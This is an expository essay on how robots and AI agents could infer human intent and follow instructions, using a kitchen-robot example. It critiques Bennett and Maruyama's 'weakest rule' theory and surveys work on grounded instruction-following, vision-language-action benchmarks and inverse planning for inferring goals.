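They state two conditions for inferring intent correctly. The two agents must have similar compulsions, meaning drives such as hunger, pain and pleasure, and comparable past experiences. Otherwise the agents will have learned different rules, and the robot will attribute to the woman a purpose that only it would have had. For an artificial agent, the compulsions would be objective functions, which score outcomes as a reward does. An agent given only an objective function could try things out, collect the pairs that score well and use them as its own ostensive definition.

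Bennett and Maruyama admit that objective functions resembling human feelings seem very difficult to construct. They suggest that an agent without them could still observe people's visible pain and pleasure, which could help bring its objective functions closer to human ones.

### Choosing a rule from two examples

A small case shows what choosing the weakest rule involves. Suppose every object in the kitchen is either a mug or a plate and either clean or dirty, and the robot can bring an object or leave it. This gives eight possible pairs of object and response. The woman teaches the robot with two examples, in which it should bring a clean mug and leave a dirty one. At least three rules reproduce both examples.

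| Rule | Clean mug | Dirty mug | Clean plate | Dirty plate | Pairs permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness rule: bring if clean, else leave | bring | leave | bring | leave | 4 |
| Clean-mug rule: bring only clean mugs, else leave | bring | leave | leave | leave | 4 |
| Permissive rule: bring clean mugs, leave dirty ones, anything goes for the rest | bring | leave | either | either | 6 |

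The permissive rule is the weakest because it permits the most pairs. But the woman almost certainly meant one of the others, and a robot following the permissive rule might bring her a dirty plate. We also can't use weakness to choose between the two likely rules, because each permits four pairs.

The example also counts against the claim that the weakest rule leaves out coincidences. Both of the woman's examples happened to involve mugs. The cleanliness rule doesn't depend on whether an object is a mug, but the permissive rule applies only to mugs.

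Bennett and Maruyama could reply that two examples, both of mugs, are not representative. But the problem remains if the woman adds a third example, in which the robot should bring a clean plate. This example rules out the clean-mug rule and the current form of the permissive rule. The weakest rule now lets the robot do anything with dirty plates, and it permits five pairs, while the cleanliness rule permits four. As long as the robot can express such a rule, the weakest one will leave open what to do in every situation the robot has not been shown.

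### Vocabulary and the distribution of tasks

Bennett later defined weakness exactly in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023). The definition starts with a vocabulary, which is a finite set of conditions that are each true or false of any state of the world. A statement is a set of these conditions that can all be true together. Its extension is the set of all statements that contain all of its conditions, and its weakness is the size of that extension. "Clean" is therefore weaker than "clean and a mug". A rule is also a statement, so the agent can consider only the rules its vocabulary can express.

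This could solve the robot's problem. Suppose its vocabulary includes the condition "the robot brings the object exactly when it is clean", but no condition that links its response to whether the object is a mug. It could then express the cleanliness rule but neither of the other two, so selecting by weakness would give the cleanliness rule. With a different vocabulary, it would give the clean-mug rule, so whoever chooses the vocabulary largely determines which rule is selected.

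In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2024), Bennett calls the system that fixes the vocabulary, such as a computer or a body, a bottleneck on intelligence. He also attributes the success of the Apperception Engine, a DeepMind program that finds rules behind sequences, to its vocabulary. The program's designers tailored its language to such sequences and allowed only rules that hold universally. In Bennett's view this made its hypotheses weak, but it also left the program unable to represent anything that does not fit that form.

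*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) argues that vocabularies are not arbitrary. Engineers design programming languages for a purpose, and natural selection favours bodies that can adapt, so useful weak rules tend to be easy to express. This defence is reasonable for animals, but for the kitchen robot it means that engineers must already know which distinctions matter to the people it will serve.

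Bennett's proof that the weakest rule is the best choice also assumes that all tasks are equally likely. A task consists of some situations and the decisions that are correct in them. The examples form a smaller "child" task, and the agent hopes that its rule will also work for the larger "parent" task. Let *N* be the set of possible decisions outside the situations in the examples, and *Z<sub>h</sub>* the set of decisions that rule *h* permits. Any subset of *N* might turn out to be correct, so there are 2<sup>|*N*|</sup> possibilities. Bennett gives the probability that *h* generalises as

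2<sup>|*N* ∩ *Z<sub>h</sub>*|</sup> / 2<sup>|*N*|</sup>,

which is greatest for the weakest rule.

In the kitchen, *N* contains the four pairs that involve plates, so there are 16 possibilities. The formula gives the permissive rule a probability of 16/16 and each of the others 4/16. But it counts a rule as successful if it permits all the correct decisions, even if it also permits wrong ones. Under Bennett's own, stricter definition, a rule generalises to a task only if it permits *exactly* the correct decisions in that task's situations. When the task covers all four kinds of object, each of the three rules meets this standard in just one of the 16 cases, so the weakest rule has no advantage. The proof seems to need the looser standard, which would be of little use to a robot deciding what to do with a dirty plate.

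Bennett defends the assumption about tasks on the grounds that any other would imply that the environment prefers some goals to others. That may be a fair starting point for an agent about which nothing else is known, but the robot's tasks come from a person, who does prefer some goals to others. The psychologist Navarro has analysed how people guess hidden rules when most rules are true of only a small proportion of things, and reports experimental evidence that this assumption is reasonable for numbers. The same may well be true of requests. A person usually wants very few of the things in a kitchen brought to her, which favours the clean-mug rule over the other two.

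### Weak and short rules in binary arithmetic

Bennett argues formally against the view that the shortest explanation of the data is the most likely to generalise. He points out that a short statement can be very strong, such as "all things are blue crabs". He also constructs a task for which one rule has one condition and permits two decisions, while another has two conditions and permits four. An agent that prefers short rules would choose the first, while one that prefers weak rules would choose the second.

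Bennett compared the two preferences in experiments on adding and multiplying small binary numbers. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer, which made 16 correct strings for each operation. The program deleted the bit at the same position in every string, and the task was to restore it. The program computed a weakest rule and a shortest rule from between 4 and 14 of the complete strings. A rule generalised if it reproduced all 16 correct strings and no others. He ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples. The table gives the proportion of trials in which each kind of rule generalised, with 95% margins of error.

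| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest rule | Shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.11 ± 0.039 | 0.10 ± 0.037 |
| Addition | 10 | 0.27 ± 0.064 | 0.13 ± 0.048 |
| Addition | 14 | 0.68 ± 0.106 | 0.24 ± 0.097 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 0.05 ± 0.026 | 0.01 ± 0.011 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 0.16 ± 0.045 | 0.08 ± 0.034 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 0.46 ± 0.061 | 0.21 ± 0.050 |

The weakest rules generalised at between 1.1 and 5 times the rate of the shortest. The lower figure is well within the margin of error, and the higher one compares two rates close to zero. The results with 14 examples are more convincing, since the weakest rules succeeded more than twice as often in both operations. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* and *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) both mistakenly describe the range of 1.1 to 5 times as a 110–500% improvement, when it is an improvement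 of 10–400%.

Bennett also measured what share of the 16 correct strings each rule produced. With six examples of addition, the average was 0.75 for the weakest rules and 0.48 for the shortest. This measure favours weak rules, because producing wrong strings does not lower the score.

In the experiment, the counterpart of the permissive rule would reproduce the examples and allow either value for the missing bit everywhere else. It would always score 1 on this measure and always fail the exact test. Since the weakest rules averaged 0.75 and sometimes passed the exact test, the program cannot have been choosing rules of this kind. Something in the vocabulary or in the search for rules must have excluded them. The experiments therefore show that choosing the weakest rule can work well once the most permissive rules are excluded, but they don't show how to exclude those rules in a kitchen.

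The comparison was also with an unusually simple idea of shortness, which counts only the length of the rule. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) uses a method that adds a second cost, for describing the examples to someone who already knows the rule:

*C*(*h*, *E*) = *C*(*h*) + *C*(*E* | *h*), where *C*(*E* | *h*) = −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*E* | *h*).

Suppose the robot sees someone bring a clean plate. The cleanliness rule makes this response certain, so describing it requires no bits. A rule that treats bringing and leaving a plate as equally likely needs one bit to record which happened. This method therefore penalises permissive rules as well as long ones, and Bennett's experiments do not show that choosing rules by weakness would work better.

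### When a machine means what it says

*On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (Bennett, 2023) extends the theory to communication. Bennett defines an organism by its vocabulary, its experiences, the symbols it can learn from them, its feelings and its preferences. Feelings give the organism its goals. Following Hume's point that an "is" cannot imply an "ought", Bennett treats feelings as the "ought" from which an organism derives all the others. Something has meaning for an organism if it calls up symbols to which the organism can attach feelings. If it calls up several, the organism uses the one it prefers.

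To infer another's intent, the organism asks why it would act that way in the other's place. It considers the goals that would explain how the other has affected it, keeps those it would most prefer itself, and chooses the weakest of these. Unlike in the 2021 specification, preference now comes before weakness. A robot that preferred clean things, as people do, would first reject any goal that allowed it to bring dirty plates, and only then choose the weakest goal. But the robot then depends even more on having preferences like those of the woman it is watching.

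Bennett argues that communication grows out of attempts to manipulate others. If two organisms affect each other, each gains by predicting and influencing what the other does. Each must also allow for the other's attempts to do the same. When they meet repeatedly, both can benefit from cooperating, and they may settle on shared signals.

Bennett's definition of meaning adapts Grice's. A speaker means something by an utterance if she intends the hearer to interpret it with a symbol roughly equivalent to her own, to recognise this intention, and to interpret it that way because of that recognition. Two symbols are roughly equivalent if the feelings, experiences and preferences attached to them are similar enough. Bennett gives five conditions for comprehending meaning. The organisms must be able to affect each other, have similar feelings, similar experiences and similar preferences, and be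 "reasonably performant", which roughly means they act as sensibly as natural selection would require.

He concludes that language models "do not mean anything at all" by what they say, mainly because no feelings drive them. If a model has any impetus, he writes, it comes from our prompts. People have evolved to infer the motives behind language, so they read motives into a model's replies, as users of the chatbot ELIZA did in the 1970s. He compares this to a cat attacking its own reflection.

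His second reason is that the models are not reasonably performant, because they need enormous amounts of data and may not learn weak enough representations. He asked Bing Chat about a little-known person whose jobs and hobbies appeared on different websites, and its answer was that several people had the same name. He adds that a model's replies can still be useful.

Bennett's examples of poor performance come from Bing Chat in February 2023 and from earlier work on GPT-3's arithmetic, so they are weak evidence about later models. In 2025, he himself described newer systems such as OpenAI's o3 as hybrids that combine learned approximation with more structured reasoning. It is also unclear why a slow learner could not mean what it says.

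The argument from feelings is harder to answer, but it proves less than Bennett claims. A lack of *human* feelings would show only that a model does not mean what we would mean by the same words. Bennett allows that a machine with different feelings might mean what it says and be incomprehensible to us. To show that models mean nothing at all, he needs the stronger premise that they have nothing that could serve as feelings. Yet he says that reward functions can simulate feelings, if we set aside the question of conscious experience. Developers train many language models with rewards based on human preferences, so a critic could say that these models have preferences in Bennett's sense. Bennett could reply that the reward operates in training and no longer drives the model when it talks to someone. The critic could then ask why a disposition produced by past rewards doesn't count as a preference.

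Another reply is that words can get their meaning from other words. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey by Tadahiro Taniguchi and colleagues that Bennett and Maruyama cite, explains that a word may be grounded in sensorimotor information or may get its meaning from words that are. A model trained on images as well as text might have enough grounded words to give the rest meaning. Bennett would presumably answer that images supply experience but not feelings.

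By Bennett's standard, the kitchen robot would not fully comprehend the woman's request if it had never wanted anything like a cup of tea, even if it had carried many mugs and always brought her the right one.

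## Teaching an agent instructions through what it does itself

Bennett and Maruyama did not say how an agent would work out the meaning of a word from records of what it has seen and done. Engineers have built systems that do parts of this. The systems differ in what the agent learns by acting and in what people still have to supply, such as names for things, a reward, or descriptions of what the agent has just done.

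### Categories from sight, sound and touch

A robot can form categories before anyone teaches it a word. Suppose it picks up every object in the kitchen and records how each one looks (*v*), how it sounds when shaken (*a*) and how it feels in the gripper (*h*). A clustering program assumes that each object belongs to some hidden category *k*, and that each category tends to produce certain readings. In a simple version,

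*P*(*v*, *a*, *h*, *w*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *P*(*k*) *P*(*v* | *k*) *P*(*a* | *k*) *P*(*h* | *k*) *P*(*w* | *k*),

and the program adjusts the categories until they make the recorded readings as likely as possible. Here *w* is the word someone says while the robot is holding the object, which the formula treats as one more reading. If the robot has put 30 objects in one category and has heard "mug" with five of them, it will expect the word to fit the other 25 as well. When it hears "mug", it can also predict roughly what it will see and feel.

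*Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues, 2018), a later survey than the one Bennett and Maruyama cite, suggests that clustering could work for actions too. An agent that repeats an action in many situations can group its attempts by what had to be true beforehand, how it moved and what resulted. Its concept of the action is what the attempts have in common. The agent attaches words to these concepts only after forming them.

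Taniguchi and colleagues prefer the term "symbol emergence" to "symbol grounding". They object that Harnad treated the words people exchange and the representations in their heads as the same kind of thing, and left out how meanings change over time and differ between communities. The distinction matters in practice because a robot's categories can be sensible without matching anyone's language. A robot that sorts things by handling them might separate full mugs from empty ones, for which English has no separate nouns. The robot therefore needs people's words to correct its categories as well as to name them. According to the survey, robots could not yet learn symbols well enough to communicate with people in this way.

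### Rewards for following instructions

A robot that can sort objects still has to learn what to do when someone says "put the mug on the tray". One way to learn this is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and gets a reward when it succeeds. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained an agent this way in a simulated 3D room. It saw the room from its own viewpoint, received a short written instruction and chose among 26 actions, such as moving forward, looking left and gripping. It got a reward for finding or lifting the right one of two objects. If it chose the wrong one, the episode ended with no reward.

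The agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When Hill and colleagues then told it to lift the others, it did so almost perfectly. In a similar test, it put objects on a bed or a tray with over 90% accuracy, although it had previously only lifted those objects. Both tasks were easier than they would be in a real kitchen, because in the simulation an object's shape hardly affects how the agent has to lift it.

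How well the agent coped with new combinations depended on its viewpoint. Hill and colleagues built a simpler version of the putting task in a flat grid, where the agent saw the whole room from above. It practised putting three objects on the bed, and they tested it on seven others. It succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 63% in the 3D room. When they showed the agent only a small area centred on itself, the training task became harder, but success with the new objects rose to 60%. This is probably because the agent now always appeared in the same place in its own view. An object one step ahead then looks the same from anywhere in the room, whereas when the agent sees the whole room, it has to learn to recognise that situation at every location. Each figure is an average over only five agents, and in the grid the agents varied a good deal.

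Moving around also helped. The agent scored 100% on instructions such as "find a red ball", where it had encountered the colour and the shape separately but never together. A network of almost the same design, which saw one still image and had to answer "left" or "right", scored 80%. Hill and colleagues think the agent's many views act as extra data. If they are right, a robot might learn as much from video filmed by somebody walking around the kitchen, so this experiment does not show that the robot has to choose its own movements.

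Negation was much harder. In a room with two objects, the agent was told to find, for example, something that was *not* a box. After training on negated instructions with six different words, it was right only 40% of the time with new words, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Accuracy rose to 60% with 40 training words and 78% with 100.

### Learning to judge success

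A program could reward the agent in these rooms because the simulator keeps track of where everything is. Nobody has such a program for a real kitchen, and writing one for "tidy the counter" would first require defining "tidy". In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a second network alongside the policy to replace such a program. Given an instruction *c* and a state *s*, the second network outputs *D*(*c*, *s*), its estimate of the probability that *s* fulfils *c*. The policy receives a reward of 1 whenever *D*(*c*, *s*) is above 0.5.

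The judge learns from a fixed collection of instructions paired with states that fulfil them, and from states the agent has reached in its own attempts. It minimises

*L* = −E[log *D*(*c*, *s*<sup>+</sup>)] − E[log(1 − *D*(*c*, *s*<sup>−</sup>))],

where *s*<sup>+</sup> comes from the collection and *s*<sup>−</sup> from the agent's attempts. The judge therefore does best by accepting the first kind of state and rejecting the second.

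But as the agent improves, more of its attempts succeed, and the judge learns to reject those too. The judge then gets worse, and so does the agent. To prevent this, Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the agent's states by the judge's score and threw out the highest-ranked ones as probable successes. Throwing out the top 75% worked best.

In a grid of coloured blocks with 990 possible instructions, such as to put a red circle above a blue square, the agent succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on a hand-written reward. It did equally well on instructions kept out of training. The judge needed more than 100,000 examples for the agent to perform at its best, and with 8,000 the agent reached 60%. In a second task, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes. Nobody wrote a reward function for this task, and people checked 200 results by eye. The agent built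 the right shape in 92% of cases with four blocks, but in only 24% when four more of another colour were in the way.

Bennett and Maruyama's weakest rule can allow anything in situations the examples do not cover. The judge avoids this problem because the second term of *L* penalises it for accepting the agent's early mistakes, so those mistakes help to define the instruction.

The judge also separates what an instruction asks for from how to do it. After training the agent, Bahdanau and colleagues made the red squares impossible to move, which cut its success on instructions involving them from 98% to 52%. The agent then practised with the same judge, without new examples from people, and its success rose to 69.3%. A robot with a new gripper might similarly relearn how to fetch a mug. However, this judge evaluates only single states, so it could not assess whether the robot had carried the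 mug carefully.

### Turning failures into examples

An untrained robot rarely earns a reward, wherever the reward comes from. Hindsight relabelling gets more out of its failures by storing each one as a success at whatever the robot did achieve. Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *ACTRCE*, combined this idea, which others had developed for goals such as target positions, with goals expressed in language. Their method works as follows:

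1. Choose an instruction *g* and let the agent act on it until the attempt ends in some state *s<sub>T</sub>*.
2. Get a description *g′* of what the agent has achieved in *s<sub>T</sub>* from a "teacher".
3. Store every step of the attempt as if the instruction had been *g′*, with a reward of 1 at the end.
4. Train the policy on a random sample of the stored steps, and repeat.

If the agent was told to go to the armour but ended up at the blue torch, the attempt becomes an example of how to go to the blue torch. The learning algorithm must therefore be able to use experience gathered while pursuing a different goal. Chan and colleagues found that the agent also needed negative examples, so they added teachers that name something it has *not* achieved.

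Suppose the kitchen robot makes 1,000 attempts and does what it was told in 20 of them. Without relabelling, it has 20 positive examples. If 600 of the attempts, including those 20, end in something a person could describe, such as a mug in the sink or a spoon on the floor, relabelling gives it 600 positive examples. It could have more, since "the mug is in the sink" and "the blue thing is in the sink" may describe the same result. But the examples will show whatever the robot already tends to do. If 500 of them show it knocking things onto the floor, it will be best at following instructions to knock things onto the floor.

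In a 3D game with seven objects, Chan and colleagues' agent followed 80% of instructions, compared with 8% for the same learning algorithm without relabelling. On tasks that combined two instructions, such as going to one object and then another, the figures were 97% and about 12%. The agent learned about as well when the teacher gave descriptions only during the first 1% of training, presumably because by then it was succeeding often enough to learn from the ordinary reward. Each result comes from only two training runs, and the teacher was a program that read the state of the game. A human teacher would be slower and make mistakes.

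In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2020), human operators steered a simulated robot arm around a tabletop, opening drawers and moving blocks as they liked. Other people then watched short clips and wrote the instruction they would have given to get from the first frame to the last. Only about 0.1% of the data needed these labels. For the rest, the last image of the clip served as the goal. One network mapped images into a space of goals, another mapped sentences into the same space, and a single policy learned to imitate the operators' movements given any point in it. The policy could therefore learn most of its motor skills from unlabelled clips and still respond to language.

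The resulting policy succeeded at 68.6% of individual instructions covering 18 tasks, compared with 20.0% for a policy trained on 100 purpose-made demonstrations of each task. Part of the difference was due to the amount of data, but a policy trained on the same amount of free play still reached 47.1%. When Lynch and Sermanet added a language model trained on ordinary text, success rose to 74.1%, and the policy handled synonyms it had not been trained on much better. Text therefore helps, even though the policy learns what to do with its arm from the clips.

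The relabelled behaviour in this study came from the operators. The robot never tried anything out during training, and Lynch and Sermanet note that their method does not let it improve through its own practice.

Relabelling and a learned judge can teach the robot which states fit an instruction, but not why anyone would give it. If the robot knocks a mug into the sink, a teacher can truthfully tell it that it has put the mug in the sink. But nobody wanted the mug there, so the example contains no information about when or why a person would want that. The people who labelled the clips were also imagining instructions for things that had already happened, and had no purpose of their own. The woman might ask the robot to put the mug in the sink because the mug is dirty or because she needs counter space. If the sink is full, she might be happy with the dishwasher in the first case and a shelf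 in the second.

### Vision-language-action models

As of late 2026, much of the research on robots that follow instructions uses vision-language-action models, single neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Examples include π<sub>0.5</sub>, from the company Physical Intelligence, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5. Developers usually start from a network trained on images and text from the web, so the model has already learned to connect "mug" with pictures of mugs. They then train it to imitate large numbers of demonstrations, in which a person usually controls the robot.

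The demonstrations are the robot's own experience in the sense that its cameras and joints recorded them. They therefore show the world from the robot's point of view, which Hill and colleagues' results support. But a person chose the movements, and the demonstrations contain few of the failures that would show the robot what an instruction rules out. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *LIBERO-Plus* that some newer methods add reinforcement learning, which lets the model learn from its own attempts.

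These models score very well on standard tests. LIBERO, the most popular, is a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket, and many models succeed at over 95% of them. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from barely visible changes in where the objects start. So a model that recognises the scene can do the right thing without reading the instruction.

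Fei and colleagues found that at least one model mostly ignored its instructions. When they had a language model reword the instructions, the success rates of ten vision-language-action models fell by 25 percentage points on average. Of the six other kinds of change they tried, only a new background did less harm. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest models, fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. To test whether this was because it understood language well, they gave it no instruction at all. It did about as well as before on the set of tasks that involve picking up different objects, and got significantly worse only on long tasks. They then changed the target object in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object.

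Fei and colleagues conclude that the models tend to ignore instructions completely, which seems too strong for some of them. Rewording the instructions cut OpenVLA's success from 76.5% to 26.8% and π<sub>0</sub>'s from 94.2% to 61.0%, so the words must have affected what those models did, even if only by confusing them.

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>0.5</sub> and saw similar failures. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a random string of letters, the robot made nearly the same movements and still put the salad dressing in the basket. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the air where the bottle would have been. It could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but it failed when one instruction asked for both. These were individual demonstrations rather than measured rates. In the systematic tests, scores above 90% fell as low as 0.0%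 when objects moved or the task changed slightly. π<sub>0.5</sub> did a little better, succeeding 38% of the time on one set of tasks with objects in new positions, where the other two always failed.

Practice alone does not seem to solve the problem. RIPT-VLA, one of the models trained with reinforcement learning, scored 80.1% on Fei and colleagues' reworded instructions and 68.4% on their full benchmark, slightly below OpenVLA-OFT's 81.5% and 69.6%. This is not surprising if the robot practices in scenes that allow only one task, because it can earn just as much reward there by ignoring the words as by following them. Hill and colleagues' agent had to attend to the instruction because it had two objects in front of it and got no reward for choosing the wrong one.

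Later models do better on LIBERO-Plus. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied examples, which raised its total score from 67.9% to 79.5%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports scores of 87.8% overall and 91.2% on reworded instructions for a model trained on the official LIBERO demonstrations. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a planner that breaks the instruction into steps and a separate module that moves the arm, so the module never receives the reworded instruction.

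These scores don't show that the models now follow instructions. Rewording an instruction doesn't change the task, so a robot that ignored language would perform just as well after the rewording. The planner might help because it has to produce different steps for soup and for sauce, but the arm module could still ignore those steps. To find out, researchers would have to change the task in the instruction while keeping the scene the same.

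### Three checks for a builder

The kitchen robot's builder can find out whether it follows the words or only recognises the scene. In training, for example, people might have asked for the blue mug whenever it stood next to the kettle.

| What the person says | Robot that only recognises the scene | Robot that follows the words |
|---|---|---|
| "Bring the blue mug" | brings the mug | brings the mug |
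| "Fetch me that blue cup" | brings the mug | brings the mug |
| "Bring the blue bowl" | brings the mug | brings the bowl |
| Nothing | brings the mug | has no way to know what to bring |

The most informative check is to swap instructions while leaving every object in place. If people ask for the mug and the bowl equally often, a robot that ignores the words can succeed at most half the time. The builder should first make sure that the robot can pick up both, and record which object it reaches for as well as whether it succeeds. Otherwise a clumsy grasp of the right object will look like a misunderstanding. The check also takes a fair number of trials, because even with 200 independent trials, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), following the LIBERO-PRO procedure, uses 200 trials for each score and reports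 changes of task separately from changes of wording.

The builder can test whether the robot has learned the words separately by giving it combinations it wasn't trained on. For example, the builder can train it to lift every object but put only some of them on the tray, then ask it to put the others there. When an instruction mentions a "blue mug", the counter should also have a blue bowl and a green mug on it, so that the robot needs both words to choose the right object. Some tests should include "not", since Hill and colleagues' agent did so badly with it.

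The builder should then test the robot without giving it an instruction. Ideally it would wait or ask, though a model trained only on demonstrations may never have seen an example of waiting. If it brings the mug as often as it did when someone asked for it, it can guess the task from the scene alone. Its ordinary score in that kitchen is then very weak evidence of whether it understood the request.

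## Inferring another agent's goal by running one's own policy

People often show what they want without asking for anything. The woman in the kitchen picks up a mug and steps left, towards the kettle and away from the sink. Bennett and Maruyama gave no algorithm for inferring her goal from these actions, but a robot that uses its own policy as a self-model can calculate how likely each goal is.

### The kettle or the sink

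If the woman chooses as the robot does, its policy π(*a* | *s*, *g*) also describes her. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that her goal is *g*, once the robot has seen her take action *a* in situation *s*:

*P*(*g* | *a*, *s*) ∝ *P*(*g*) π(*a* | *s*, *g*).

Here *P*(*g*) is the prior, the probability of that goal before she moved. The robot multiplies the two numbers for each goal, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. When she moves again, the robot uses the result as the new prior. Researchers call this inverse planning because it infers a goal from actions, whereas planning chooses actions to reach a goal.

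Suppose the robot's policy gives each action a weight of exp(−*C*), where *C* is the cost that would still remain afterwards, such as the distance left to walk. A step left leaves a cost of 3 to the kettle and 5 to the sink, and a step right does the reverse. If the robot wanted to get to the kettle, it would step left with probability

*e*<sup>−3</sup> / (*e*<sup>−3</sup> + *e*<sup>−5</sup>) = 0.88,

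and if it wanted to get to the sink, with probability 0.12. With equal priors, one step left therefore gives the kettle a probability of 0.88. A second step with the same cost difference raises it to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98.

The result also depends on the prior and on how reliably people take the shortest route. The robot can account for this reliability by using exp(−β*C*) as the weight, where β is large for someone who nearly always does so and small for someone who often wanders. The table gives the probability that the woman is going to the kettle.

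| What she does | Equal priors, β = 1 | Prior of 0.2 for the kettle, β = 1 | Equal priors, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step left | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Two steps left | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| One step left, then one right | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A step is evidence only if it brings her closer to one goal than to the other. If she walks forward and is then equally far from both, the probabilities don't change. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that keeps a Bayesian estimate of a person's strategy and steers the interaction towards situations where their behaviour will reveal most about their goal. The kitchen robot might hand her the mug halfway between the kettle and the sink, so that her first step has to bring her closer to one than to the other.

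People's judgements follow the formula quite closely, at least in simple mazes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, people soon thought B unlikely. When the wall had no gap, the same movement left them undecided between A and B. The formula gives the same results, because an agent heading for B would probably have used the gap if there was one.

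The version that best matched these ratings allowed the goal to change after each step with probability γ. With γ at 0, every step counts, and a step left followed by a step right leaves the robot undecided, as in the table. With γ at 1, only the latest step counts, and the robot gives the sink a probability of 0.88. The best fit was γ = 0.25 and β = 2.0.

Baker and colleagues' model treats any other departure from the shortest route as random noise. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) argues that this misses higher-level mistakes. If someone makes two trips to the sink because she planned badly, the model can explain the second trip only as noise or a change of mind.

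The formula does not specify whose policy π is. Baker and colleagues used a general-purpose planner, which they describe as an intuitive theory of how agents behave, so a theory-theorist could accept their account. The method becomes a form of simulation when π is the observer's own policy.

### One network for oneself and the other player

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that work this way and called the method Self Other-Modeling. Two agents share a small grid and can see everything in it except each other's goals. They cannot communicate. Each has a network *f* that takes the situation, the agent's own goal and its guess at the other's goal, and outputs probabilities for its next action. The agent uses the same network, with the same weights, in two ways:

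- to act, it computes *f*(*s*<sub>self</sub>, *z*<sub>self</sub>, *z̃*<sub>other</sub>);
- to infer, it computes *f*(*s*<sub>other</sub>, *z̃*<sub>other</sub>, *z*<sub>self</sub>).

In the second case, the agent sees the grid as if it stood where the other stands, and the guess *z̃*<sub>other</sub> goes where its own goal would normally go. The guess starts with every goal equally likely. When the other agent moves, the network's output gives the probability of that move under the current guess, and the agent adjusts the guess to raise that probability. It usually makes ten adjustments per move. The network's weights change only at the end of the game, when the agent learns from its own reward in the ordinary way.

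This approximates the formula. The agent looks for the goal that best explains what it saw, without a prior based on what others usually want. Each adjustment also uses only the latest move, so earlier moves matter mainly through the guess they produced.

The swap also relies on a questionable assumption. When the agent simulates the other player, it enters its own true goal as that player's guess about it. The simulated player therefore already knows what the agent wants, although the real one has to infer it from the agent's moves. The kitchen robot would make a similar error if it assumed that the woman knew it was about to use the sink.

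Raileanu and colleagues compared their agent with three others, training each five times. The simplest had no model of the other player. The second had an extra output that learned to predict the other player's next move. The third used a separate network for this prediction, as He and colleagues had proposed in 2016, and passed that network's internal state to the policy. They also gave a further agent the other player's true goal, to show how well an agent could do with perfect information.

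In the coin game, the grid holds four coins of each of three colours, and each player has one colour as its goal. Both receive the same reward. If together they collect *m* coins of one player's colour, *n* of the other's and *k* of the third, the reward is

*R* = *m*² + *n*² − *k*².

Collecting four coins of each player's colour and none of the useless third colour earns 32, while collecting four of one player's colour and two of each other colour earns only 16, so each player needs to find out which colour the other wants. The Self Other-Modeling agent clearly beat the three baseline agents. It picked up more coins of its partner's colour than of the useless colour, though fewer than of its own. The baseline agents picked up the partner's colour and the useless one equally often. Two of them could predict the partner's next move about half the time, but they had not learned from this which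 coins it wanted.

In the competitive recipe game, each player needs three items, such as two suns and a star, but there are too few items for both to finish. The Self Other-Modeling agent won about 75–80% of games against each of the three rivals, which won about 15–20%. It lost by a large margin to the agent that knew its opponent's goal. All the agents had first practised a version without overlapping recipes, where they completed their recipes about 90% of the time, so the difference in wins was probably not due to basic skill.

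In the door game, the two players have to do different things. Each has a goal behind one of five doors, and a door stays open only while someone stands on its switch at the far side of the grid. Both get a reward when either reaches its goal. The player who goes to a switch must therefore ignore its own goal and work out the other's. The Self Other-Modeling agent still did best on average, but by a smaller margin. It can interpret a player walking to a door only after it has learned to walk to doors itself, and it has to learn to stand on switches too. It also needed more moves to identify the other player's goal, which left less time to help.

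Across the three games, the agent identified the other's goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes. Raileanu and colleagues counted a guess as correct only if it stayed correct until the end of the game. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of the correct guesses came within the first five moves. Raising the number of adjustments per move from one to five improved performance in the coin game by 6.9%, but going from ten to twenty added less than 0.45%. The adjustments make the agent slower to train than the agents it was compared with.

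These results don't show that the Self Other-Modeling agent did better because it used its own policy. It also had a list of possible goals and a network that took the other agent's goal as input. The agent with the separate network had neither, and learned only to predict moves. A fairer comparison would use a separate network that also took a goal as input and inferred it in the same way.

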